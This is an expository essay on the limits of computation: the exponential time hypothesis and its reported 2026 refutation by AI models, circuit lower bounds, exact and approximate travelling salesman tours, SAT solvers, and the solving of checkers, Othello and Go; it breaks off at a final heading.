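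Gasarch counts Knuth among the serious people who think that P = NP. Knuth commented in the poll that the question is only whether a polynomial method exists, not whether anyone knows it. Mathematicians have already proved that some families of networks have a polynomial method for recognising their members, without being able to say what the method is. A proof that P = NP might therefore have little practical use, and 42 percent of those who answered expected it to have no big effect on practical computing.

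Calling the round trip NP-hard means that it has no polynomial-time method unless every problem in NP has one.

### The exponential time hypothesis

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial method, but it might still have one that is much faster than exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some number c greater than 1, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. This conjecture, called the exponential time hypothesis, is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ.

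A method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis even if P ≠ NP. For 10,000 variables that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about a year's work for the world's AI chips. The best methods known before October 2026 take about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2³⁸⁶³ for 10,000 variables.

The figure 1.307 comes from PPSZ, a program named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It sets the variables in random order. If a small group of conditions already forces a variable's value, the program uses that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. A run succeeds if every toss is right, so each forced variable doubles the chance of success. In instances with exactly one solution, the conditions force each variable with probability about 2 − 2 ln 2, or 0.614. That leaves about 0.386n tosses, so the program needs about 2^(0.386n) = 1.307ⁿ runs.

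For instances with many solutions, the first analysis of PPSZ in 1998 gave only 1.3633ⁿ. *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (Hertli, 2011) lowered this to about 1.307ⁿ with a slightly modified program. Ignoring smaller factors, 2¹⁰⁰ steps are enough for 223 variables at the 1998 rate and 258 at the later one. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) proves a rate of 1.307031578ⁿ for the original program. Even at a million variables, this improves on the classical figure of 1.3070319ⁿ by less than a factor of 1.3. The rates for other variants also differ only in the later digits.

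In July 2026 Jiang and Cai wrote that researchers believed no subexponential method exists, that is, one whose running time eventually stays below cⁿ for every c above 1. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found such a method. Anthropic announced a similar result from its own model a few hours later. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies date their proofs to 16 October.

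Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies every step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they have warned against treating their involvement as certification.

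The hypothesis is probably false, since a Lean check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely. People still have to confirm that the formal statement refutes the hypothesis, and when the first reports appeared nobody had read either proof in full. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) overstates the hypothesis by describing it as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every answer. For 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, while 1.307ⁿ is only about 4 × 10¹¹.

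A refutation would not settle whether P equals NP, because neither new method runs in polynomial time. It also would not help anyone solve an actual instance. The exponent in Anthropic's method is a constant times n log log n/√(log n). Without the constant, it is still 0.66n at 2¹⁰⁰ variables, which is higher than the 0.386n for PPSZ.

The unreviewed preprint *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how large an instance would have to be before the new method is faster. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a general 3-SAT instance would need about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, a number that would take about a gigabyte to write down. An instance with only as many conditions as variables would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, which is more than the number of protons that could fit in the known universe.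 Below about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables, OpenAI's main algorithm simply tries every answer.

Many researchers had proved that if the hypothesis is true, other problems must take at least a certain time to solve. Those proofs are still valid, but the lower bounds limit an AI system, or anyone else, only if the hypothesis is true. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. P ≠ NP is also still a conjecture, though it has much wider support than this hypothesis, which Williams and others openly doubted.

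### Large n, worst cases and exact answers

Most theorems in this field, like those about 3-SAT, describe what happens as n increases without limit. They also ignore constant factors, so a method that takes a million times as many steps counts as equally good. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was "an exponential algorithm that I would rather run".

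Most of these results also concern the worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about n² steps on some lists of n items. Merge sort never takes more than about n log n steps, but Quicksort is usually faster in practice. Similarly, a proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish how many of its instances are hard, or whether hard ones arise in practice.

This matters for ciphers because nearly every key has to be hard to find, and NP-hardness would not guarantee that. Levin founded a separate theory of average-case difficulty in the 1980s. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai connected worst-case and average-case difficulty for lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. He showed that a method that works on random instances of one lattice problem would also solve the worst instances of a related one.

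Problems that are hard in the worst case are often hard in practice too. A complexity theory student writing as lazygraduatestudent makes this point in an online discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The student accepts that constant factors and average cases are valid objections, but says many problems are hard both in theory and in practice, such as predicting chaotic systems.

The theorems about the round trip and similar problems also concern exact answers. A tour 1 percent longer than the shortest one may be far easier to find, although for some problems finding even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

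A lower bound may also apply only to certain methods. Any program that sorts n items by comparing pairs of them needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. A program that sorts whole numbers digit by digit makes no such comparisons, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### Why R(5,5) has no complexity class

R(5,5) is a single number, so there is no n to increase and no growth rate to measure. Any finite set of questions also lacks a growth rate, and a program can answer them all by looking them up in a stored table. Every finite problem is therefore easy by the theory's usual measures, even if nobody knows what to put in the table.

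A problem has a growth rate only if its input can vary. Here the input is a network and two smaller patterns of points and lines, and the problem is to decide whether every way of colouring the network's lines red or blue produces a red copy of the first pattern or a blue copy of the second. Whether R(5,5) is at most 43 is the instance in which the network is 43 points with every two joined, and each pattern is five points with every two joined.

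In 2001 Marcus Schaefer proved that the general problem is complete for a class one level above NP. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether something exists, such as a short tour. Schaefer's problem adds a second layer, because one must decide whether every colouring contains at least one of two patterns. Even checking whether a single colouring avoids both patterns may require a hard search, because the patterns can be large.

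More layers give higher classes, which together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, all of these classes equal P, so it is also a conjecture that they lie above NP. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 85 percent of respondents thought that the hierarchy has infinitely many distinct levels.

Schaefer's theorem doesn't show that R(5,5) is hard to find. If both patterns always have five points, a program can check a colouring of n points in about n⁵ steps, so the second layer disappears. Also, proving that a general problem is hard doesn't prove that any one instance of it is hard.

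### A finite problem that is provably hard

Theorists can prove some results about problems of a fixed size. One example is Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem about statements on whole numbers and sets. In the version they published in 2002, the theorem says that any circuit that correctly decides which statements of up to 610 symbols are true must have more than 10¹²⁵ gates, where a gate combines two bits into one. That version reduced the required length from 617 symbols.

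They counted gates instead of steps because a program with a complete table of answers could answer in very few steps. A circuit has to contain the table, so the table's gates count towards the total.

The proof compares the number of functions with the number of circuits. A function of 430 bits gives 0 or 1 for each of 2⁴³⁰ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^430) such functions. The circuits have 2⁴²⁰ gates, each a NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Each gate takes its two inputs from about 2⁴²⁰ possible places, which allows about 2⁸⁴⁰ choices per gate and about 2^(840 × 2^420) circuits in total. Since 840 is less than 2¹⁰, that exponent is less than 2⁴³⁰. There are therefore fewer circuits than functions, so some functions have no circuit of that size.

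Next, let f be the first function in dictionary order that has no such circuit. This description is short, although computing f is very hard. Stockmeyer and Meyer found a way to write "f(x) = 1" in their language for any 430-bit input x. The statement uses 133 digits for x and 477 other symbols, 610 in all.

A circuit that decides every statement of that length can therefore compute f, if we give it the statement "f(x) = 1". Turning x into the statement takes fewer than 2³⁸ gates, so nearly all the gates needed to compute f must be in the deciding circuit. That circuit may use other kinds of gate, but five or fewer NAND gates can replace each one. After allowing for the conversion and the other kinds of gate, the deciding circuit must have more than 2⁴¹⁷ gates, which is more than 10¹²⁵.

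Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to a paradox about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables", a phrase that names that integer in eighteen syllables. Their proof avoids the contradiction because a short statement can describe f without computing it.

This bound applies to AI systems too, because a computer's run can be laid out as a circuit, with gates for the program, its stored data and each operation. A computer using the Sun's whole mass could perform at most 2²⁹⁴ operations a year, too few by a factor of about 2¹²³. Random numbers hardly help, since a circuit that uses them and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every statement of up to 614 symbols still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer give no figure for quantum circuits, but they expect a similar proof to work for statements a few thousand symbols long.

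The theorem guarantees only that a smaller circuit gets some statements wrong. If it were wrong about only a few, we could correct it by adding a table of the right answers. Using this idea, Stockmeyer and Meyer show that a circuit with fewer than 10¹²⁴ gates must be wrong about more than 10¹²¹ statements. That is still a negligible share of all the statements of that length, and they call how common the hard ones are a "wide open" question. As *Transcomputational Problems* points out, a small program might be right about every statement that anyone could come up with.

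## Hard problems solved exactly or nearly so

In 2025, William Cook and three colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no other order would save even one second. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Yet newspapers often report that no computer can find the shortest round trip through even a couple of dozen cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a typical example from the Washington Post, in which a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. That estimate is about right for a laptop that checks every tour, at 800 million a second.

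### Proving that a tour is the shortest

The proof uses the method that Dantzig and colleagues introduced in 1954, which begins by making the problem easier. We can describe a tour by giving each road between two cities a 1 if the tour uses it and a 0 if it doesn't. The easier version, called a linear relaxation, also allows fractions, such as half a road. It requires only that the fractions at each city add up to two, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. Linear programming can quickly find the fractions that give the smallest total length. Every real tour also meets this requirement, so no tour can be shorter than that total.

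This minimum is usually too low at first, often because the answer consists of several separate loops. The program then adds a rule that the fractions on the roads leaving a group of cities must add up to at least two. Even with all such rules, the answer may contain fractions. Suppose six cities form two groups of three. Cities in the same group are 2 miles apart, and each city is 1 mile from its partner in the other group and 3 miles from the other two there. The shortest answer is 9 miles long and uses all three 1-mile roads in full and half of each of the six 2-mile roads.

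No real tour is that short. A round trip that crosses to the other group has to come back, so it crosses an even number of times, and its crossings cannot be exactly the three 1-mile roads. The program can add this as a rule, which every tour obeys but the 9-mile answer breaks. The minimum then rises to 10 miles. One tour, with four 2-mile roads and two 1-mile roads, is 10 miles long, so no tour can be shorter, and proving this does not require checking the other 59 tours.

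Mathematicians call such a rule a cutting plane, because it cuts away some of the fractional answers without removing any tour. On large instances, cutting planes alone may not raise the minimum far enough, so the program also branches. It picks a road and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't. Each group gets its own relaxation and cutting planes. If the minimum for one group is no shorter than a tour already found, the program can discard that whole group.

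It therefore helps to start with a very good tour. For the Korean bars, Keld Helsgaun's heuristic program LKH found one within a day or so of receiving the distances, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. That tour was the shortest, but the proof took until March 2025, about three months later.

### The largest exact tours

The record for the largest traveling salesman problem solved exactly rose from 49 cities in 1954 to 318 in 1980 and 85,900 in 2006. The 85,900-city problem came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes it as the largest instance solved. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) explains how others can check the proof. A relaxation of the problem with 18,312 added constraints shows that no tour is shorter than about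 142,381,678 units. The best known tour was 142,382,641 units long, less than 0.001 percent more, and branching proved that no shorter tour exists.

The whole computation took about 136 CPU years, or about 2⁶³ clock ticks at 2.4 billion ticks a second. This is less than the 2⁶⁵ operations a desktop can now perform in a year, though ticks and operations are only roughly comparable. Checking the proof took 569 hours, nearly all of them spent on 826 rules that did not match any standard type.

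The largest solved instances that use real road distances are more recent:

| Year | Stops | Subproblems created by branching | CPU years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49,603 US historic sites | 830,505 | 231 |
| 2018 | 49,687 UK pubs | 557,271 | 250 |
| 2021 | 57,912 Dutch monuments | 386,025 | 97 |
| 2024 | 40,426 Japanese shops | 113,651 | 43 |
| 2025 | 81,998 Korean bars | 2,121 | 44 |

The Korean tour has the most stops but needed by far the fewest subproblems. Cook's team spent longer looking for cutting planes and tested 16 ways of splitting the tours before each branch. They wonder whether they were also lucky with this instance, since they lack the resources to repeat the experiment on many others.

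Some smaller instances are still unsolved. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* reports that the best known tour of 33,708 places in Burma is at most 0.031 percent longer than the shortest possible, and the best known tour of 71,009 places in China at most 0.024 percent longer. *More Tours of South Korea*, also from Waterloo, reports that a desktop Mac solved a much easier instance in 0.88 seconds, finding a tour of 383 Korean mountains and proving it was the shortest.

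For still larger instances, the same method can show that a tour is close to the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes an instance with 1,904,711 towns and other inhabited places across the world. Yuichi Nagata found the current record tour in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. A lower bound from June 2007 shows that it is at most 0.0471 percent, or about 3,500 kilometres, longer than the shortest possible tour.

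*Complexity no Bar to AI* says that the gap was 0.0474 percent by 2007, but that figure combines the 2007 bound with a tour from 2011. Based on the record tours Waterloo lists, the gap in June 2007 was about 0.067 percent. Better tours have narrowed it since then, but nobody has published a better bound.

### How a SAT solver learns from its failures

SAT solvers, like the one McKay used for R(5,5), look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and they also avoid checking most of the possible combinations. A typical solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the terms in a condition are false, the last one has to be true, and that may force further values. When nothing more follows, the solver guesses again, and it continues this way until it either satisfies every condition or reaches a contradiction.

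A simple program would respond to a contradiction by reversing its last guess. A modern solver first works out which guesses caused it. Suppose the list includes these three conditions:

- not-a or not-c or d
- not-a or not-c or e
- not-d or not-e

The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses the values of 20 unrelated variables, and then guesses that c is true. The first two conditions force d and e to be true, which breaks the third. Because this contradiction depends only on a and c, the solver adds a new condition, "not-a or not-c", goes back to the point just after it guessed a, and makes c false. The simple program could run into the same contradiction for every setting of the 20 variables, about a million times.

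Since the new condition follows from the old ones, it stays true for the rest of the search. A solver may learn millions of such conditions and combine them to find others. If it reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, the original conditions have no solution. The learned conditions, listed in order, form a proof that a much simpler program can check.

### Two to the power 7,825

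In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to answer a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for deciding whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

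The numbers up to 7,825 can be coloured with two colours in 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways. Physics Forums' *Ramsey Theory* reports that researchers reduced the problem to about a trillion cases. The computation took two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes.

This problem has more colourings than the 2⁵¹⁵¹ for 102 people that a brute-force proof of R(6,6) = 102 would have to check, and far more than the 2¹⁰³⁵ needed to show by brute force that R(5,5) is at most 46. Yet solving it took 800 cores two days, which is only 4.4 CPU years, while Angeltveit and McKay's two computations for R(5,5) took 80 CPU years. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how much work a problem needs.

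One reason the triples were easier is that we can ignore many of the numbers. More than 1,300 of them belong to no triple in the range. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can colour it last, giving it the opposite colour if the other two match. We can therefore ignore that triple, which may leave another number in only one triple. Repeating this leaves 3,745 numbers, which have 2³⁷⁴⁵ colourings, fewer than for 102 people but many more than the 2⁹⁰³ for 43 people.

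The conditions are also very short. If two numbers in a triple are red, the third has to be blue, which may complete a blue pair in another triple and force a red, so one guess can force a long chain of other colors. Heule and his colleagues tested which guesses forced the most, used those to split the problem into cases, and gave the cases to a solver that learns from contradictions.

Each condition in the search for R(6,6) involves six people and the 15 lines between them. A program must colour 14 of those lines the same before it can deduce the colour of the last one. A group of 102 people also contains about 1.3 billion groups of six, whereas there are fewer than 10,000 Pythagorean triples among the numbers up to 7,825. A solver would therefore have to make many more guesses before it reached a contradiction, and each contradiction would usually rule out much less.

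### Random conditions

*Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that planning problems can turn into SAT instances with millions of variables and conditions, which solvers routinely handle. It argues that the average case is much easier than the worst. But in one well-studied kind of average case, solvers struggle with problems of fewer than a thousand variables.

To make a random 3-SAT instance, we repeatedly pick three variables at random, toss a coin for each to decide whether to negate it, and add the result as a condition. Whether the instance has a solution depends mostly on r, the number of conditions per variable. Solutions usually disappear when r is about 4.27. Physicists calculated this figure, and experiments agree with it, but nobody has proved it. Each condition rules out one-eighth of the possible settings, so with n variables and rn conditions, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ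 × (7/8)^(rn). This average stays above one until r is about 5.19, because a few instances have enormous numbers of solutions.

Instances well below this threshold have many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. Well above it, a solver tends to reach a contradiction after a few guesses. The hardest instances of a given size are close to the threshold, where a solver may have to guess many variables before reaching a contradiction.

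At about 4.2 conditions per variable, specialised heuristics can find solutions to instances with a million variables. These programs cannot prove that an instance has no solution, which is much harder. In 2001, Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen reported that their solver could prove this for instances near the threshold with up to 700 variables, though the largest took weeks. The practical limit still seems to be hundreds of variables, not thousands. These solvers do far better than the theory guarantees. A few weeks on a computer of that time is about 2⁵¹ steps, while the PPSZ bound of 1.307ⁿ is about 2²⁷⁰ steps for 700 variables.

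There is also a proof that learning from contradictions cannot solve this problem in general. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi studied random instances with a fixed number of conditions per variable, high enough that almost none of them has a solution. They showed that for nearly all of these instances, any proof of unsolvability that these solvers could produce must be exponentially long. The result would hold even if P = NP, because it concerns one method and not every possible program.

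The same method can fail on problems that people find obvious. For example, 31 guests can't each have their own chair if there are only 30 chairs. When this problem is written as yes-or-no conditions, with one variable for each pairing of guest and chair, it is extremely hard for an ordinary SAT solver, though a program that can count solves it immediately. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the resolution proofs these solvers rely on grow exponentially with the number of guests.

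The difficulty of an instance therefore depends on whether it has structure the method can use. Many industrial instances do, but random ones near the threshold have very little.

### Tours with a guarantee

Someone planning a route may be happy with a tour that is a little longer than the shortest. Theorists measure methods for finding such tours by their approximation ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the length of the method's tour to the length of the shortest. A method with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a tour more than 50 percent longer than the shortest.

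If the distances can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a useful ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. In a network of n cities where some pairs have no direct road, we can give each real road a length of 1 and each missing road an enormous length. The shortest tour then has length n if some tour uses only real roads, and is enormous otherwise. A method with any reasonable guarantee could tell these two cases apart, and doing so is NP-hard.

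Real distances are better behaved, because going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. This makes the problem "metric", and a method from the 1970s by Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov then guarantees a ratio of 3/2. It has three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set of roads that connects all the cities. This costs no more than the shortest tour, since removing one road from a tour leaves all the cities connected.
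2. Find the cities where an odd number of these roads meet, and add the cheapest roads that join them in pairs. Now every city has an even number of roads, so a traveller can drive along each road once and return to the start.
3. Follow that route, but skip any city already visited. The direct distances guarantee that skipping never makes the route longer.

The pairs in the second step add at most half the length of the shortest tour. If we take the shortest tour and skip every city except those with an odd number of roads, we get a smaller tour, which always has an even number of cities. Its alternate legs therefore form two sets, each joining the cities in pairs. Together the two sets are no longer than the shortest tour, so the shorter set is at most half its length. The total for both steps is therefore at most one and a half times the length of the shortest tour.

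For more than forty years, nobody improved on 3/2 for all metric instances. Then Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, proved that a similar method lowers the ratio by at least 10⁻³⁶. The method first solves the linear relaxation, then picks the connecting roads at random so that a road with a fraction of one-half appears about half the time. On average, the total length of the pairs is then slightly less than half that of the shortest tour.

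On the world tour, a saving of 10⁻³⁶ of the length would be far smaller than the width of a proton. The result matters because it shows that the 3/2 guarantee can be improved. The method may also perform much better than has been proved, since Karlin and colleagues know of no instance where its tours average more than 4/3 of the shortest possible length.

*Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the result to a vehicle that has to drive down certain streets and return to its depot. It also improves on 3/2 by at least 10⁻³⁶, and cites two further improvements for ordinary tours.

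Special cases of the travelling salesman problem allow better guarantees. If the cities are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, polynomial-time methods can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest, although the work grows quickly as the percentage shrinks. If the distance between two cities is the fewest roads connecting them, the best guaranteed ratio to the shortest tour was 7/5 for more than a decade. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, lower it to 89/64, about 1.39.

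Many researchers suspect that the shortest metric tour is at most 4/3 times the minimum from the relaxation that includes the rule about leaving groups of cities but no further cutting planes. In the six-town example, the ratio is 10/9. According to Gupta and colleagues, nobody has proved the 4/3 conjecture even for this special case.

### When even a rough answer is hard

Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to show that approximating the metric traveling salesman problem within any ratio below 111/110 is NP-hard. The previous bound was 117/116. No polynomial-time method can therefore guarantee a tour within 0.9 percent of the shortest unless P = NP. The best known guarantee is just under 50 percent, and whether guarantees between these two figures are achievable is an open question.

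The proof starts with a list of equations, each stating whether the sum of three unknown bits is even or odd. Johan Håstad had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish a list in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from one in which barely more than half can. The proof then replaces each equation with a small network of roads, called a gadget, in which a tour must be longer if the bits it represents break the equation. Joining the gadgets gives a map, and the length of its shortest tour shows which kind of list it came from.

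The difference in length, as a percentage of the tour, depends on how efficient the gadget is. AlphaEvolve searched for better gadgets, and one it found has 12 points and 20 roads. Testing such a gadget means checking about 11! (40 million) constraints, so Nagda and colleagues needed a program that could do it in about a second.

The world tour of 1.9 million places is within 0.05 percent of the shortest, even though it is NP-hard to guarantee 0.9 percent for every metric instance, including maps made of millions of gadgets. These results don't conflict, because the world tour is a single instance, with distances much like those on a flat map, and its gap comes from a lower bound computed for that instance alone.

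For 3-SAT, the limit is known exactly. If we set each variable by a coin toss, a condition on three different variables fails for only one of the eight possible outcomes, so on average we satisfy 7/8 of the conditions. A program can easily find a setting that does at least this well. Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when every condition can be satisfied, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP.

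Almost no guarantee is possible for finding the largest group of people who all know one another. Among n people, naming any one person gives a group at most n times too small. Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that improving this factor to n raised to any fixed power below 1, even n^0.99, is NP-hard. With a million people, a factor of n^0.9 would still allow a program to return a group of four when the largest had a million.

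### Everyday problems

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* points out that problems like these come up in daily life. The guarantees available for them vary greatly:

| Problem | Best known guarantee in polynomial time | What is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest round of errands | Just under 50 percent too long | Guaranteeing less than 0.9 percent too long |
| Most valuable luggage within a weight limit | Any fixed percentage below the best | Finding the exact best |
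| Fewest vans for a set of boxes | An excess that grows only as the logarithm of the number of vans needed | Telling whether two vans are enough |
| Fewest time slots for exams with no clashes | Hardly better than one slot per exam | Any much better guarantee |
| Largest group of mutual friends | Hardly better than one person | Any much better guarantee |

Everyday-sized problems are often easy to solve exactly. Eight errands allow only 20,160 round trips from home, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. The article nevertheless suggests that finding out whether such a route can be improved takes exponential time.

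A program can also find the most valuable selection of 50 items to pack within a 23-kilogram limit without checking all 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible selections. It considers the items one at a time and records the most valuable selection for each total weight in grams, which takes about 50 × 23,000 steps, or just over a million. This packing problem is NP-hard only because the weights could be very long numbers.

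Finding a time when a dozen people can meet, another of the article's examples, isn't NP-hard. We just cross off every slot when someone is busy. Scheduling becomes hard when there are many meetings with overlapping guests, which is much the same problem as the exam timetable. A registrar has no useful worst-case guarantee for that problem. But students on the same course tend to take the same exams, so the clashes form a pattern that a solver may be able to use. Any timetable that fits into the exam period is also good enough.

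## Games and decisions in which the best choice cannot be computed

In a game such as chess, unlike in exam timetabling, an opponent looks for weak points in the player's choices. The best move depends on how the opponent will reply, which depends on what the player could do next, and so on to the end of the game. Solving a game means working out its result when neither side makes a mistake.

### Working back from the end

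Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because every move leaves one or two. With four or five, the player to move can win by leaving three. With six, the player to move loses, because every move leaves four or five.

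Backward induction starts with finished games and labels each earlier position from the positions it leads to. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Any other position is a draw. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, uses the same rule for games with scores in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A position is then worth the best score that the player to move can secure.

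In the counter game, the losing piles are the multiples of three, so a player facing a million counters should take one. The player can work this out without labeling the other 999,999 piles. Nobody has found such a pattern for chess or Go, so a program has to search.

Researchers distinguish several degrees of solution. A strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise. A weak solution gives the result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but no strategy.

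Hex, in which one player tries to connect the left and right sides of a board and the other the top and bottom, has an ultra-weak solution for every board size. The first player can always force a win, but the proof doesn't provide a strategy for doing so. Every game has exactly one winner, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the second player had it, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never does any harm in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

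### Positions and budgets

John Tromp, a computer scientist, estimated the number of chess positions from random samples and counted the legal Go positions exactly. His figures are far larger than those for the games that programs have solved:

| Game | Positions | As a power of two | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2⁶⁹ | A draw, proved in 2007 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 2⁹³ | A draw, according to a 2023 preprint |
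| Chess | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 2¹⁴⁸ | Unknown |
| Go on the ordinary board | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁶ | Unknown |

If labelling a position took one operation, a university cluster could label every checkers position in about six days. The world's AI chips would need about 2⁴⁸ years to do the same for chess. The Sun-powered computer could easily label every chess position, and at one silicon atom per position the finished table would weigh about 1/3,000 as much as the Moon. Labelling every Go position would exceed even the limit set by the Sun's whole mass by a factor of 2²⁷².

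### How checkers was solved

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989 and announced that they had solved the game in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). They reported that their forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the game's possible positions.

The researchers who solved checkers worked backward from the end of the game and forward from the start. They labelled all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer as wins, losses or draws, and compressed the labels into 237 gigabytes. Checkers players must capture when they can, so games soon reach one of these positions, and the forward search could stop there.

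The forward search could also skip most moves. To prove that White can hold a draw, a program has to consider every Black move but needs only one good White reply to each. Black has seven opening moves. Once the team had proved that one of them led to a draw, they only had to show that none of the other six won for Black. For five of these they analysed a single White reply.

Alpha–beta search applies this idea throughout the game. As soon as it finds one reply that refutes a move, it ignores the other replies. If each position has b moves and the search looks d moves ahead, there are about b^d lines of play, but in the best case the program examines only about b^(d/2) of them. Schaeffer's team calculated that, on very optimistic assumptions, checkers would have 8⁴⁷ lines to examine, or about 3 × 10⁴². The best case reduces this to about 10²¹, which was still too many, so the team also needed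 the endgame tables.

Their solution is weak, meaning that their program never loses from the starting position, but the proof may not show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Even with excellent compression, a strong solution would need a table of perhaps 10¹⁸ bytes, about 200 times El Capitan's working memory.

The extra computation needed for a stronger guarantee is easier to measure on a small board. For Othello on a 6-by-6 board, Takizawa examined 1.3 billion positions to find a weak solution. He needed 43 billion for what he calls a semi-strong solution, which gives the right answer whenever at least one player has played perfectly so far. He also tried to list everything that could arise on the board, but ran out of storage after more than 4 × 10¹² positions.

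### The claim about Othello

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), by the same researcher, reports a weak solution of the full 8-by-8 game, with perfect play leading to a draw. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and picked 2,587 whose results would together settle the game. These led to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which he solved with a modified version of the program Edax. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed he gives, that is about 2⁶⁷ ticks of a processor's clock, only four times the desktop's one-year budget.

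The claim is credible but has had little independent checking. Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023) noted that nobody had refereed or verified it, and nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the whole proof since. In a forum discussion, *Othello is solved (weakly)* (ernest, 2023), one poster worried that a change to Edax might make it overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the changed code and approved it. Takizawa has published his code and data, and argues that a stray hardware error would be very unlikely to change the final result.

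### What chess and Go might take

The search covered 2⁴⁷ of 2⁶⁹ positions in checkers and 2⁶⁰ of 2⁹³ in Othello, so in both games its exponent was about two-thirds of the exponent for all positions. If the same ratio held for chess, a weak solution would require searching about 2⁹⁹ positions. At a hundred steps per position, roughly the number used for Othello, the search would take the world's AI chips about 50 years at their peak speed.

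Two games are weak evidence, and chess is probably harder to solve. Every Othello move fills a square, so a game lasts at most 60 moves, and checkers has forced captures, but chess has neither constraint. Schaeffer's team expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time. For Go, the same rule gives 2³⁷⁷ positions, still far more than the 2²⁹⁴ operations that a computer with the Sun's mass could perform in a year at most.

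Computers have solved Go only on tiny boards. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The largest boards solved so far have 30 points, compared with 361 on the ordinary board.

Go is also harder than its number of positions suggests. Under the positional superko rule, a player may not recreate any earlier position, so the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game. A program therefore cannot always safely reuse a result when it reaches the same position by another route. Kharma and Schintke found a quick test for when reuse is safe, which cut the search by a factor of about 6,000. The rule can also change the score. On the 4-by-7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule, but wins by only 12 under superko.

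### Boards of any size

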